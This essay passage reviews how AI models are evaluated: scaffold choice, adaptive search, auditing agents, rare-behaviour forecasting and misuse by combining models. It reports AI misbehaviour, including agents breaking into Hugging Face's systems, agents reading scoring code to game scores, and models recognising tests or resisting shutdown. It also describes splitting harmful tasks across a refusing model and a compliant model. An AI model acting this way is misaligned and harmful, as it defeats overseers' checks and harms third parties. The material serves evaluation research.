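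A tool can also supply wrong information. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that had the correct identifier but replaced it with a wrong one from a web search, then calculated a wrong answer. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, agents without tools often scored close to those with tools and occasionally beat them.

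An actor can remove a tool that hurts performance, which suggests a way to restore monotonicity. Let *s*\*(*x*) be the highest score in any configuration at or below *x*, which is the best that someone with those resources could achieve. Then *s*\* never falls as resources grow, because an actor with more resources can always use a weaker configuration. But measuring *s*\*(*T*) requires testing the configurations below *T*, which the shortcut of testing only *T* was meant to avoid.

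### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. When irrelevant Python code replaced the probability statements, longer reasoning lowered Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% but improved that of OpenAI's o3.

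The largest fall in this group of tasks, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1, is harder to interpret. It comes from sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. An answer may be long because the model had already gone wrong, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the error. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

On logic puzzles, Opus 4 improved with a moderate budget, got worse, then recovered at longer lengths. A tester therefore can't assume performance has peaked when it first drops.

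The researchers designed these tasks to produce inverse scaling, so the results show that it happens but not how common it is. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer, and McFadyen and colleagues found large gains from bigger budgets on expert-level questions. These gains may depend on what limits the model's performance. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that the benefit of further reasoning flattens on tasks that depend on knowing facts. That fits the gpt-oss study, where taking the most popular answer from many copies of the model didn't improve its biology scores. For a biology evaluation, a bigger budget may be less useful than more fine-tuning or better sources.

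### Whether there is a single strongest setup

Even if more tokens and more tools always helped, a team would still have to choose a scaffold. The invented example below has two scaffolds and two kinds of task. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, and the developer treats an average of 50% as dangerous.

| Kind of task | Simple loop | Planner | Better scaffold for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
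| Answering biology questions | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Writing analysis code | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| Average | 45 | 48 | 58 |

Neither scaffold is better on every task. The planner has the higher average, so a team testing only its strongest configuration would report 48% and pass the model. But a user who picked the better scaffold for each task would reach 58%. The best scaffold can also vary by model. In Starace's study, the scaffold that worked best for Gemini was the worst for Claude Haiku, so a developer can't safely reuse the best scaffold from its last model.

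The best setup can also depend on how many attempts the actor gets. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran the model Kimi in the OpenCode scaffold on 30 competition mathematics problems, four times each. Without tools, 116 of the 120 attempts were correct, compared with 104 with tools. But those 116 came from solving 29 problems every time and the thirtieth never, while the version with tools solved all 30 at least once. Someone with a single attempt should remove the tools. Someone who can try four times and recognise a correct answer should keep them. (Removing the tools also changed the prompt, so the tools may not be the whole explanation.)

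### Why the shortcut fails for propensities

The shortcut makes much less sense for propensities. A stronger setup makes a model more capable, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model behave worse. It may even improve behavior, for example if the scaffold includes a careful reviewer that catches deceptive answers the plain chat window would show to the user.

Gema and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to ask models whether they would be content to be switched off, and varied how long the models reasoned. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose slightly from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. The worst setting was therefore long reasoning for Sonnet and short reasoning for o3. The evidence is thin, since these are stated preferences on one set of questions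 and most of the study's other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. But it is enough to show that a tester can't pick the worst reasoning length in advance.

Removing refusals causes a more basic problem, because the tendency to refuse is itself one of the propensities a test may need to measure. The anti-refusal version of gpt-oss was right for measuring biological knowledge, but it would be useless for estimating how often the released model complies with dangerous requests. Its training may also have changed other behaviours.

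For many propensities, the team also wants to know how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use, which it can't learn by testing only the strongest configuration. Suppose a model misleads its user in 0.2% of runs in the most capable configuration, which accounts for 1% of use, and in 1% of runs in the ordinary chat product, which accounts for the rest. The overall rate is 0.99%, about five times what a test of the strongest configuration would find. A propensity campaign needs to cover the common configurations, weighted by how much people use them, along with any rare ones that the team has reason to worry about.

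### Taking the best of several setups

For capabilities, the simplest fix is to run several strong setups and take the best score for each task. In the hypothetical campaign, running five setups three times on each of 100 tasks costs $15,000.

Taking the highest score across configurations overcorrects, because that score may be partly due to luck. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task in each of five setups, and the team runs each setup once. The chance that at least one run succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. That is the right number for an actor who can try five times and tell which attempt worked, but it is nearly three times the chance of success for an actor with one attempt.

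METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes an extreme version of the strongest configuration. METR calculated the score of a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best agent it had tested on that task. The composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did this to check that its tasks could register higher scores. It warns that the composite's figure is biased well upwards, because the best result on each task may be due to luck or cheating. It doubts that anyone could build an agent that came close to this figure with one attempt per task.

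The team can largely solve the problem by choosing the best setup for each task from the first 1,500 runs, then rerunning only those setups on all 100 tasks for another $3,000. On average, the maximum from the first round is too high, and the score from the second is too low because some of the chosen setups were merely lucky and a different one would have been better. Reporting both gives a rough range for the best that these five setups could do, but doesn't show how well a sixth would do.

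Teams should treat the model's checkpoints in the same way. A team might have one from before safety training, one without refusals and one fine-tuned for the domain, and the fine-tuned one may not be the strongest at everything. Running each in the same setups and keeping the highest score takes little compute compared with training them. Running the previous model also helps reveal poor elicitation. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and a slightly longer one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The increase matched the trend and OpenAI's own benchmark results. If the newer model had scored lower, poor elicitation would have been an obvious possible cause.

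### Sizing a safety margin

A team can also assume that its best score is lower than the model could achieve and leave a margin below the threshold. Deciding how large to make the margin is difficult.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of the bugs, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

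The margin can be applied to the odds of success, because adding the 29-point difference to every score would put a model that scored 80% above 100%. The odds are 0.33/0.67 = 0.49 at a 33% success rate and 0.622/0.378 = 1.65 at 62.2%, so the better scaffold multiplied the odds by about 3.3. If the team's danger threshold is 60% and its best setup scores 40%, multiplying the odds of 0.67 by 3.3 gives 2.2, or a success rate of 69%, so the model might be over the threshold. To stay under 60% after the margin, it would have to score below about 31%.

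The size of the margin depends heavily on the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The Cybench gap multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which would raise the team's 40% to 51% and leave the model under the threshold. The researchers suspect that the gap is smaller because people had put far less effort into eliciting Cybench performance.

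The four-point gain in the gpt-oss study would give an even smaller margin, raising 40% to 44%. One team found that gain by trying a few more methods, whereas many competing developers produced the SWE-bench gap on a popular public benchmark. A model that many people want to misuse is more like the SWE-bench case. But a serious pre-release team should start well above Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, so the full factor of 3.3 is probably too large for it. The most relevant figure would be the gap between developers' own pre-release scores and the best scores that others later reached with the same models.

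Because the evidence is so uncertain, I would use the margin to decide when to do more work. In the example, a score below 31% would pass. If the score fell between 31% and 60%, the team would try more scaffolds, longer fine-tuning and more attempts. A score above 60% would need no margin.

### Relying on the developer's word

An outside tester usually needs the developer's help to find the strongest setup, because the developer knows more about its model. Before reporting on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of assurances. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR says it assumed these statements were true and did not independently verify them.

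The assurance about elicitation covers only techniques that help "drastically", so it may not cover a method that raised scores modestly. It also covers only what OpenAI knew at the time. If OpenAI had withheld a better scaffold, METR could not have discovered this from its own logs.

METR could check some things itself. Tokens beyond 5 million per attempt brought only modest gains. In the Codex scaffold, the estimated time horizon was below an hour. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the main estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating runs as successes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

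These checks left a wide margin for the model METR tested, because METR considers even a 20-hour horizon too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The margin for future models was narrower, since METR's pessimistic projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. If a better scaffold had doubled the measured horizon, the same growth rate would have put the projection at about 27 hours, past the 20 hours that METR's conclusion relied on. OpenAI's assurance therefore mattered more for the forecast than for the tested model.

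OpenAI also had some control over publication, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer could make testers less dependent on its word by running its best scaffold on their tasks and giving them the logs, so they could compare its setup with theirs.

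## Searching for the worst configuration instead of running a fixed suite

Comparing a few good setups doesn't show whether a better one exists. To find out, a team can run an adaptive search, using the results so far to choose what to try next.

An adaptive search looks for the configuration where a behaviour happens most, while a fixed suite is used to estimate how often it happens across a stated distribution of configurations and tasks. The team chooses the tests in a fixed suite before seeing any results. If every model takes the same tests, the team can also compare models fairly.

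A random sample and a search for the worst configuration can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model deceives its user in 30% of runs when one particular scaffold is combined with one particular prompt style, and in 0.2% of runs otherwise. In the invented campaign, that pairing makes up 1 in 50 configurations, so a random sample would put the overall rate at about 0.8%. A successful search would report 30%. The developer can use the 0.8% to estimate how many incidents to expect if people use the configurations about equally. A customer who happens to choose the bad pairing will face the 30% rate.

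### What zero failures show

A fixed suite can put an upper limit on a failure rate even when no run fails. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At *p* = 1% this chance is just under 5%, so a team that sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of this limit.

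The bound applies only to the distribution that the runs came from. If the team runs 100 tasks three times each in one configuration, it learns nothing certain about the other 16 million configurations. Even for the configuration it tested, the team may not have bounded the rate at 1%, because repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent. If the model misbehaves every time on some tasks and never on others, the 300 runs provide only 100 independent samples, and the bound is about 3%.

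For the same $3,000, the team could draw a new random configuration and a new random task for every run. The 1% bound would then apply to the whole list, but only to the overall share of runs that fail, so some configurations could still fail very often. If the model misbehaved every time in one configuration out of 200, 300 runs would have a 22% chance of missing all such configurations. The bound also rises if the scorer misses failures, to about 1.2% if it catches 80% of them.

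### Successive halving

Successive halving is a way to find the best of many configurations without testing all of them fully. The team gives every configuration a short test, drops the worst, gives the rest a longer test, and repeats. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the basic version, which drops half of the candidates each round and splits the budget equally across rounds. The plan below starts with 81 configurations, keeps a third each time and triples the number of tasks.

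| Round | Configurations | Tasks for each | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 5 | 405 |
| 2 | 27 | 15 | 405 |
| 3 | 9 | 45 | 405 |
| 4 | 3 | 135 | 405 |
| 5 | 1 | 405 | 405 |
| Total | | | 2,025 |

Testing all 81 configurations on all 405 tasks would take 32,805 runs. At the campaign's price of $10 a run, that would cost about $328,000, compared with about $20,000 for the search.

The saving is certain, but the search may drop the best configuration. Suppose one configuration solves half of all tasks and the other 80 each solve 30%. After five tasks, about 13 of the weaker ones will have solved three or more by luck, and about 25 will have solved two. If the team drops 54 configurations in the first round, there is roughly a one in three chance that the best one is among them.

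According to the analysis in *Hyperband* (2016), the number of runs needed to identify the best configuration grows with the inverse square of its lead over each of the others. Separating two configurations whose success rates differ by 5 points therefore takes about 16 times as many runs as separating two that differ by 20 points. This matters less for a safety test than for a ranking, because a team that settles on a configuration 5 points below the best has still learned most of what it wanted to know.

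Losing a configuration that is good only at hard tasks is more serious. Suppose a planning scaffold does no better than a simple loop on easy tasks but is the only scaffold that ever solves the hardest ones. If the five tasks in the first round are all easy, every configuration may get the same score, and the planner then has a one in three chance of surviving. Dangerous capabilities often depend on the hardest steps, so the first round should include some hard tasks even if most configurations fail them.

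*Hyperband* deals with the problem by running successive halving several times, starting some runs with many configurations and short tests and others with few configurations and long tests. In this example, the team could add a run that starts with nine configurations on 45 tasks each, for 1,215 more task runs. It could also take three configurations dropped in the first round and run them on 135 tasks each. If one of them beats a finalist, the early cuts were too harsh.

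Most of the support for successive halving comes from mathematical analysis and from tuning the training settings of machine-learning models. Nobody seems to have published a trial on agent scaffolds, so we can calculate how many runs the method saves, but we don't know how close its final pick comes to the worst configuration.

### Scaffolds written by a model

Successive halving chooses among configurations that somebody has already listed. But scaffolds are programs, so a language model can write new ones. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a "meta agent" gets a description of the task and an archive of earlier scaffolds, then writes the code for a new one. The software tests the new scaffold and adds the result to the archive for the next round.

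El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the meta agent learns anything from the archive. All three versions of their search started from a library of seven existing scaffolds. In the cumulative version, the meta agent saw every scaffold written so far; in the parallel version, it saw only the original seven; and in the evolutionary version, it saw the seven with the highest scores. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over four sets of questions and three repetitions.

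| | Best scaffold's score during the search | Same scaffold on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the original library | – | 49.0 |
| Cumulative | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Parallel | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| Evolutionary | 60.3 | 55.2 |

On new questions, evolutionary search gained about 6 points over the original library, but it was no better than parallel search, in which the meta agent ignored everything it had written before. The gain depends on the subject. On graduate-level science questions, the evolved scaffold scored 28.5, compared with 30.0 for the best scaffold in the library.

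The drop from 60.3 to 55.2 probably comes from the same luck that inflates the best score among several setups, an effect that grows with the number of candidates. If 81 configurations all solve 30% of tasks, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them solves four or more of its first five. On the general-knowledge questions in El and colleagues' study, the evolved scaffold fell from 76.6 to 65.8. The team should rerun the winner on tasks not used in the search. A large drop in score is a sign that the search has been selecting for luck.

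Evolutionary search also made the scaffolds more alike. They tended to solve the same questions, while the scaffolds from parallel search together solved more of them. This matters for an evaluator because an actor can use a different scaffold for each task.

Quality-diversity search deliberately keeps the configurations varied. The team divides them into cells, for example by the campaign's four classes of prompt style and 32 sets of tools, which makes 128 cells. At each step, the search changes a configuration from one cell and tests the result. It keeps the new configuration if its cell is empty or if it beats the one already there. The search ends with the best configuration found in each cell. With 1,000 steps and 15 tasks per step, this would cost the campaign $150,000. The scores need the same rerun on new tasks. El and colleagues didn't test this method, but their similarity results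 show the problem it addresses.

On two of the four question sets, a designed scaffold became cheaper per correct answer than the original library after about 15,000 questions. On the other two, it never did. A company that wants cheap answers might therefore give up, but an evaluator still has a reason to pay, because a scaffold that moves a model over a danger threshold is worth finding even if nobody would use it for ordinary work. The questions in this study had known answers and took little time, so the gain from a designed scaffold may be larger or smaller on long tasks with tools.

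### Auditing agents

The situations in which a model might deceive or disobey somebody can't be listed any more than prompts can. Auditing agents write such situations themselves. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", which describes a situation in ordinary language. In one example, a wealth-management firm asks for portfolio advice, and the files show that the adviser will get instructions tomorrow to favour high-risk investments.
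2. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the tools and their outputs. It reacts to what the target model does, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting conversations and revises the seed instructions.

For its first comparison, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five auditor models each tried every instruction once per target, for a total of 555 conversations per target. These were enough to find deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with misuse, but did not estimate how common those behaviours are. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 instructions and explains that absolute scores depend on how many of them could bring out the behaviour in question,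 a number that is "largely arbitrary".

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool to Petri, measures how often a behaviour occurs. The researcher describes one behaviour, and a model writes many scenarios around it and plays them out with the target. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that a judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. The developers ran three suites of 100 conversations for each of four behaviours on 16 models, or 19,200 conversations. They recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to find out how widespread it is. The rate applies to the scenarios that the evaluator model wrote, and nobody knows how often real users create similar ones.

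Some researchers turn the results of a search into a fixed suite. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combined scenarios from Bloom, Petri and human writers and ran them on 24 models from nine providers. This allows comparison between models, but a team doing the same should check which model the search targeted, because a suite made from situations in which one model behaved badly will probably be harder for that model than for its competitors.

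The clearest measurement of what adaptation adds comes from *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan et al., 2026). The paper studies a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers gave auditing agents a general description of four behaviours that had contributed to the incident and had them try to bring out each one in an open model, GLM 5.2. The baseline was a set of independent audits, which differ only by chance. In the adaptive version, audits ran in waves, and a reviewer model read each wave before proposing ideas for the next.

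The independent audits eventually produced all four behaviours. The rarest, in which an agent asks other agents for help through shared storage, took most of the computing. Running the audits in waves cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of seeing this behaviour by a factor of 2.2. For example, if one independent audit in 100 produced it, a team would need 161 independent audits for an 80% chance. Running in waves would reduce the computing to the equivalent of about 73.

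That is a modest gain, and it comes from one behaviour of one model. Slocum and colleagues also knew what they were looking for. They point out that standard tests don't measure most of these behaviours and that people had not flagged them as especially worrying, so a team working before the incident might not have looked for them.

Another approach is to train a model to do the searching. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to take a response and generate a prompt that might have produced it. They then used reinforcement learning to make its prompts more likely to produce the target behaviour. The aim is to approximate the distribution of prompts given the behaviour. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability of the prompt times the probability that the prompt leads to the behaviour, so it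 favours prompts that are natural and effective.

According to 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, the nonprofit lab Transluce has trained similar agents and uses them to calculate a "propensity bound", a lower bound on how often a behaviour occurs. A lower bound is simple to calculate when the team knows how common a configuration is. For example, if a search finds a pairing of scaffold and prompt style in which the model deceives its user 30% of the time, and that pairing accounts for 2% of use, the overall rate must be at least 0.6%. The 30% has to come from fresh runs, not from the search itself.

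### Staying near the starting examples

Auditing agents depend heavily on the examples people give them. Anthropic found that current models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying scenarios people had written. An automated search may therefore test many variations on its starting examples without ever reaching a different kind of situation.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether Claude models favour their own work when judging between options, and gave the evaluator model between zero and four example conversations. A single example raised the elicitation rate, and each further similar example added less. With no examples, the evaluator chose a different but equally valid type of scenario, which brought out less of the bias. The ranking of the four models stayed fairly stable when the number of examples changed, but shifted more when the evaluator had more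 or less time to reason.

The choice of evaluator also affects the results. When four evaluator models played out the same scenarios, GPT-5 hardly brought out a planted habit of growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point out of 10 with GPT-5 as the evaluator, and by about 6 points with the others.

A team can check whether a search has covered too little by counting the distinct ideas in it. In Bloom, a suite of 50 scenarios with the diversity setting at 0.2 consists of ten ideas with four variations on each. If the behaviour depends mostly on the idea, the team has a sample of about ten. The team can also run several searches from examples that different people wrote independently. If the searches end in the same few situations, those are probably important, but if each ends near its starting examples, there are likely to be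 other situations that none of them reached.

### Searching for mistakes in the scorer

A search guided by a judge's scores can end up finding the judge's mistakes rather than the behaviour being tested for. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, and a reviewer that learns from them will propose more conversations that the judge wrongly flags.

Judges do make such mistakes. When the same judge scored Petri conversations twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, measured on only 40 conversations.

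The target can also exploit the scorer. While Slocum and colleagues were reproducing the incident by hand, some agents found a flaw in the service that hosted the test and read the scoring code. They inferred that asking other agents for help, the misbehaviour under test, would raise their score, and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. The researchers excluded these runs. An automated search that counted them would have concentrated on a setup that gave the target access to the scorer.

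Anyone evaluating a search should therefore ask who read the highest-scoring runs. It also helps to have a second judge whose scores never feed back into the search. If the second judge's scores stop rising while the first judge's keep rising, the search has probably begun to exploit the first judge.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing doesn't bound the failure rate the way 300 random runs without a failure do, because each trial depends on earlier ones and the trials don't come from a known distribution. Three hundred conversations in a search might all be variations on six ideas, none of which triggers the failure.

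The target may also have recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models in a variety of scenarios and reported no instances of them sabotaging safety research. It also found that models, when asked, could reliably tell such tests apart from ordinary use. Petri's simulated users could also give a test away, because they used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large sample of real chats.

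In *Petri 2.0*, a second model checks the auditor's messages and has it rewrite unrealistic ones. Together with improved seed instructions, this cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by about 47%. But several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. After reading the conversations, researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave were now less obvious and some models missed them. A lower misbehavior score after such a change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model behaves better.

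Anthropic has since extended this approach in Petri 3.0, whose add-on Dish runs the tests with the real system prompt and scaffold a deployed model would have. This also makes the results evidence about a particular configuration. In May 2026, the company transferred Petri to an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

A search that finds no problems is more informative if the team has measured how often it finds problems that are known to be there. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The agents auditing these models did best with tools that worked only by exchanging text with the target. Some other tools produced accurate clues that the agents failed to use, so a team has to test the whole search as well as its parts.

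Even if an agent found all 14 kinds of behaviour in such a benchmark, a team could be 95% confident only that it finds at least 81% of behaviours of that sort. Behaviours that a developer planted may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident. The team also has to check the search on different models from those used to develop it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier Anthropic project, used one environment for both and lists this among its limitations.

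### Forecasting rare behaviour from samples

A developer may want to know about behaviour too rare to appear in any sample it could practically test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample to predict how bad the worst case will be in a much larger one.

They begin with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. A query that yields a harmless answer today may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten, and a single answer can't distinguish the two. Let *p*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* exceeds. This is roughly the probability for the worst query among *n*. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

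ψ = −log(−log *p*)

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as floods. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is close to a straight line at the high end. Since one query in *n* exceeds ψ(*n*),

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ(*n*) + *b*, and so ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

(The paper's version of the last formula has the opposite sign on *b*, apparently by mistake.) They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert back with *p* = *e*<sup>−*e*<sup>−ψ</sup></sup>.

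In an invented example, a team measures 1,000 queries. The one at the top 1% has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one at the top 0.1% has one in 10,000. The formula gives *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5, and the following forecast:

| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
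| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> and then to about 10<sup>−2.7</sup>. A team that asked each of its 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 requests for dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the new method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

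About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. The method is more useful for judging whether a problem is likely to appear than for predicting its exact size.

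One of their experiments comes close to sampling configurations. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that avoided being shut down. The forecasts of the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler log-normal method. The cases where a team would need a forecast are the questions on which no sampled prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The advantage was smaller on those questions, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

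Measuring elicitation probabilities can take a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by reading off the probability of one specific answer, which ignores the other ways of wording it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each sample by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 100 of 500 samples are harmful and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 100/2,000/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

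On five small open models, these estimates matched those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities and a way to alter the model, so an outside tester would usually need the developer's help.

Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A team that groups many wordings into one prompt style and measures a single example could therefore misjudge the risk of the others by a factor of 100 or more. Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on new queries from a sample.

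Both forecasting methods assume that new queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and didn't study changes in the distribution. A beta test might provide a fair sample of next month's ordinary users, but the fitted line doesn't bound what someone will find by adjusting each attempt in response to the last.

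## Testing a model in combination with other models

The tests described so far take one model at a time, but a user who fails with one model can switch to another. A strong commercial model may be able to help with a harmful task but refuse. A small open model, which anybody can download and train not to refuse, may comply but get the task wrong. Both would pass a test for dangerous help. But if the hard part of the task looks harmless by itself, the user can give that part to the strong model and the rest to the weak one.

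### Four tasks shared between two models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this kind of misuse. The adversary has a set of models. At each turn it picks one and writes a prompt, and it wins if any output passes a fixed test within *N* turns. The adversary has to be limited in some way, because a person who could produce the output unaided could "misuse" any model by having it copy the text. In most of the study, the limit is that a human chooses one strategy in advance and software carries it out.

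The four tasks were writing code with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn a particular reader against a politician. The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the weak ones were six open models. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent.

| Task | Strong model | Weak model | Strong alone | Weak alone | Together |
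|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| Flawed code | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| Images of unrealistic scenes | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Claude 3 Opus | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.5 | 10.8 | 21.5 |

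The figures for a model alone are the better of two attempts, one in which it got the whole task in a single prompt and one in which it did every part of the divided task itself. DALL-E 3 could not make the second attempt because it had no editing function. Dividing the work barely helped a model on its own, so most of the gain came from having two different models. The reasons for failure are consistent with this. On the hacking scripts, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus refused at least 96% of the time, while the Mistral models answered 99% of the time.

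The rise from about 3% to 43% is the largest in the code experiment. Mixtral gained only 6 points, and Llama 2 13B was too weak to make much use of Opus. GPT-4 judged the code and scripts, and a model wrote the questions. GPT-4 also played the readers in the tweet experiment, so that experiment is weak evidence about real persuasion. Jones and colleagues didn't try hard to get around the strong models' refusals, and they acknowledge that on some tasks this might have worked better than combining models.

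A test with refusals removed, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, already covers much of this problem. If a version that never refuses still can't do the task, adding a willing but weaker model won't help unless that model has some special skill. The finding matters most when a developer knows its model has the ability and relies on refusals and filters to keep users from accessing it.

### Newer models

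Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested models up to GPT-5 on 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept questions that strong, unrestricted models agreed on, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. They define uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*<sub>attack</sub>(*T*) − *r*<sub>weak</sub>(*T*)

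where *r*<sub>attack</sub> is the success rate with the strong model's help and *r*<sub>weak</sub> is the weak model's rate alone. These are the percentages of correct answers, using the better of their two ways of dividing the work for GPT-5 and the same method for the other models:

| Strong model | Asked directly | With a weak model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 |
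| o3 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 |

GPT-5 scored 1.3%, far below the guessing rate, because refusals count as wrong answers. The weak model alone scored near the guessing rate, which is 25% if each question has four options. By the paper's definition, GPT-5 therefore added about 25 points, not 49. That is still a large gain from a model that refused nearly every question when asked directly.

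Combining the weak model with o3-mini, which seldom refused, helped little. Routing questions through the weak model lowered the score when a strong model would have answered them directly. This supports using a refusal-free test as a rough upper limit on what this kind of pairing can achieve. However, the answer key came from agreement among models, and choosing the right option is much easier than carrying out a plan.

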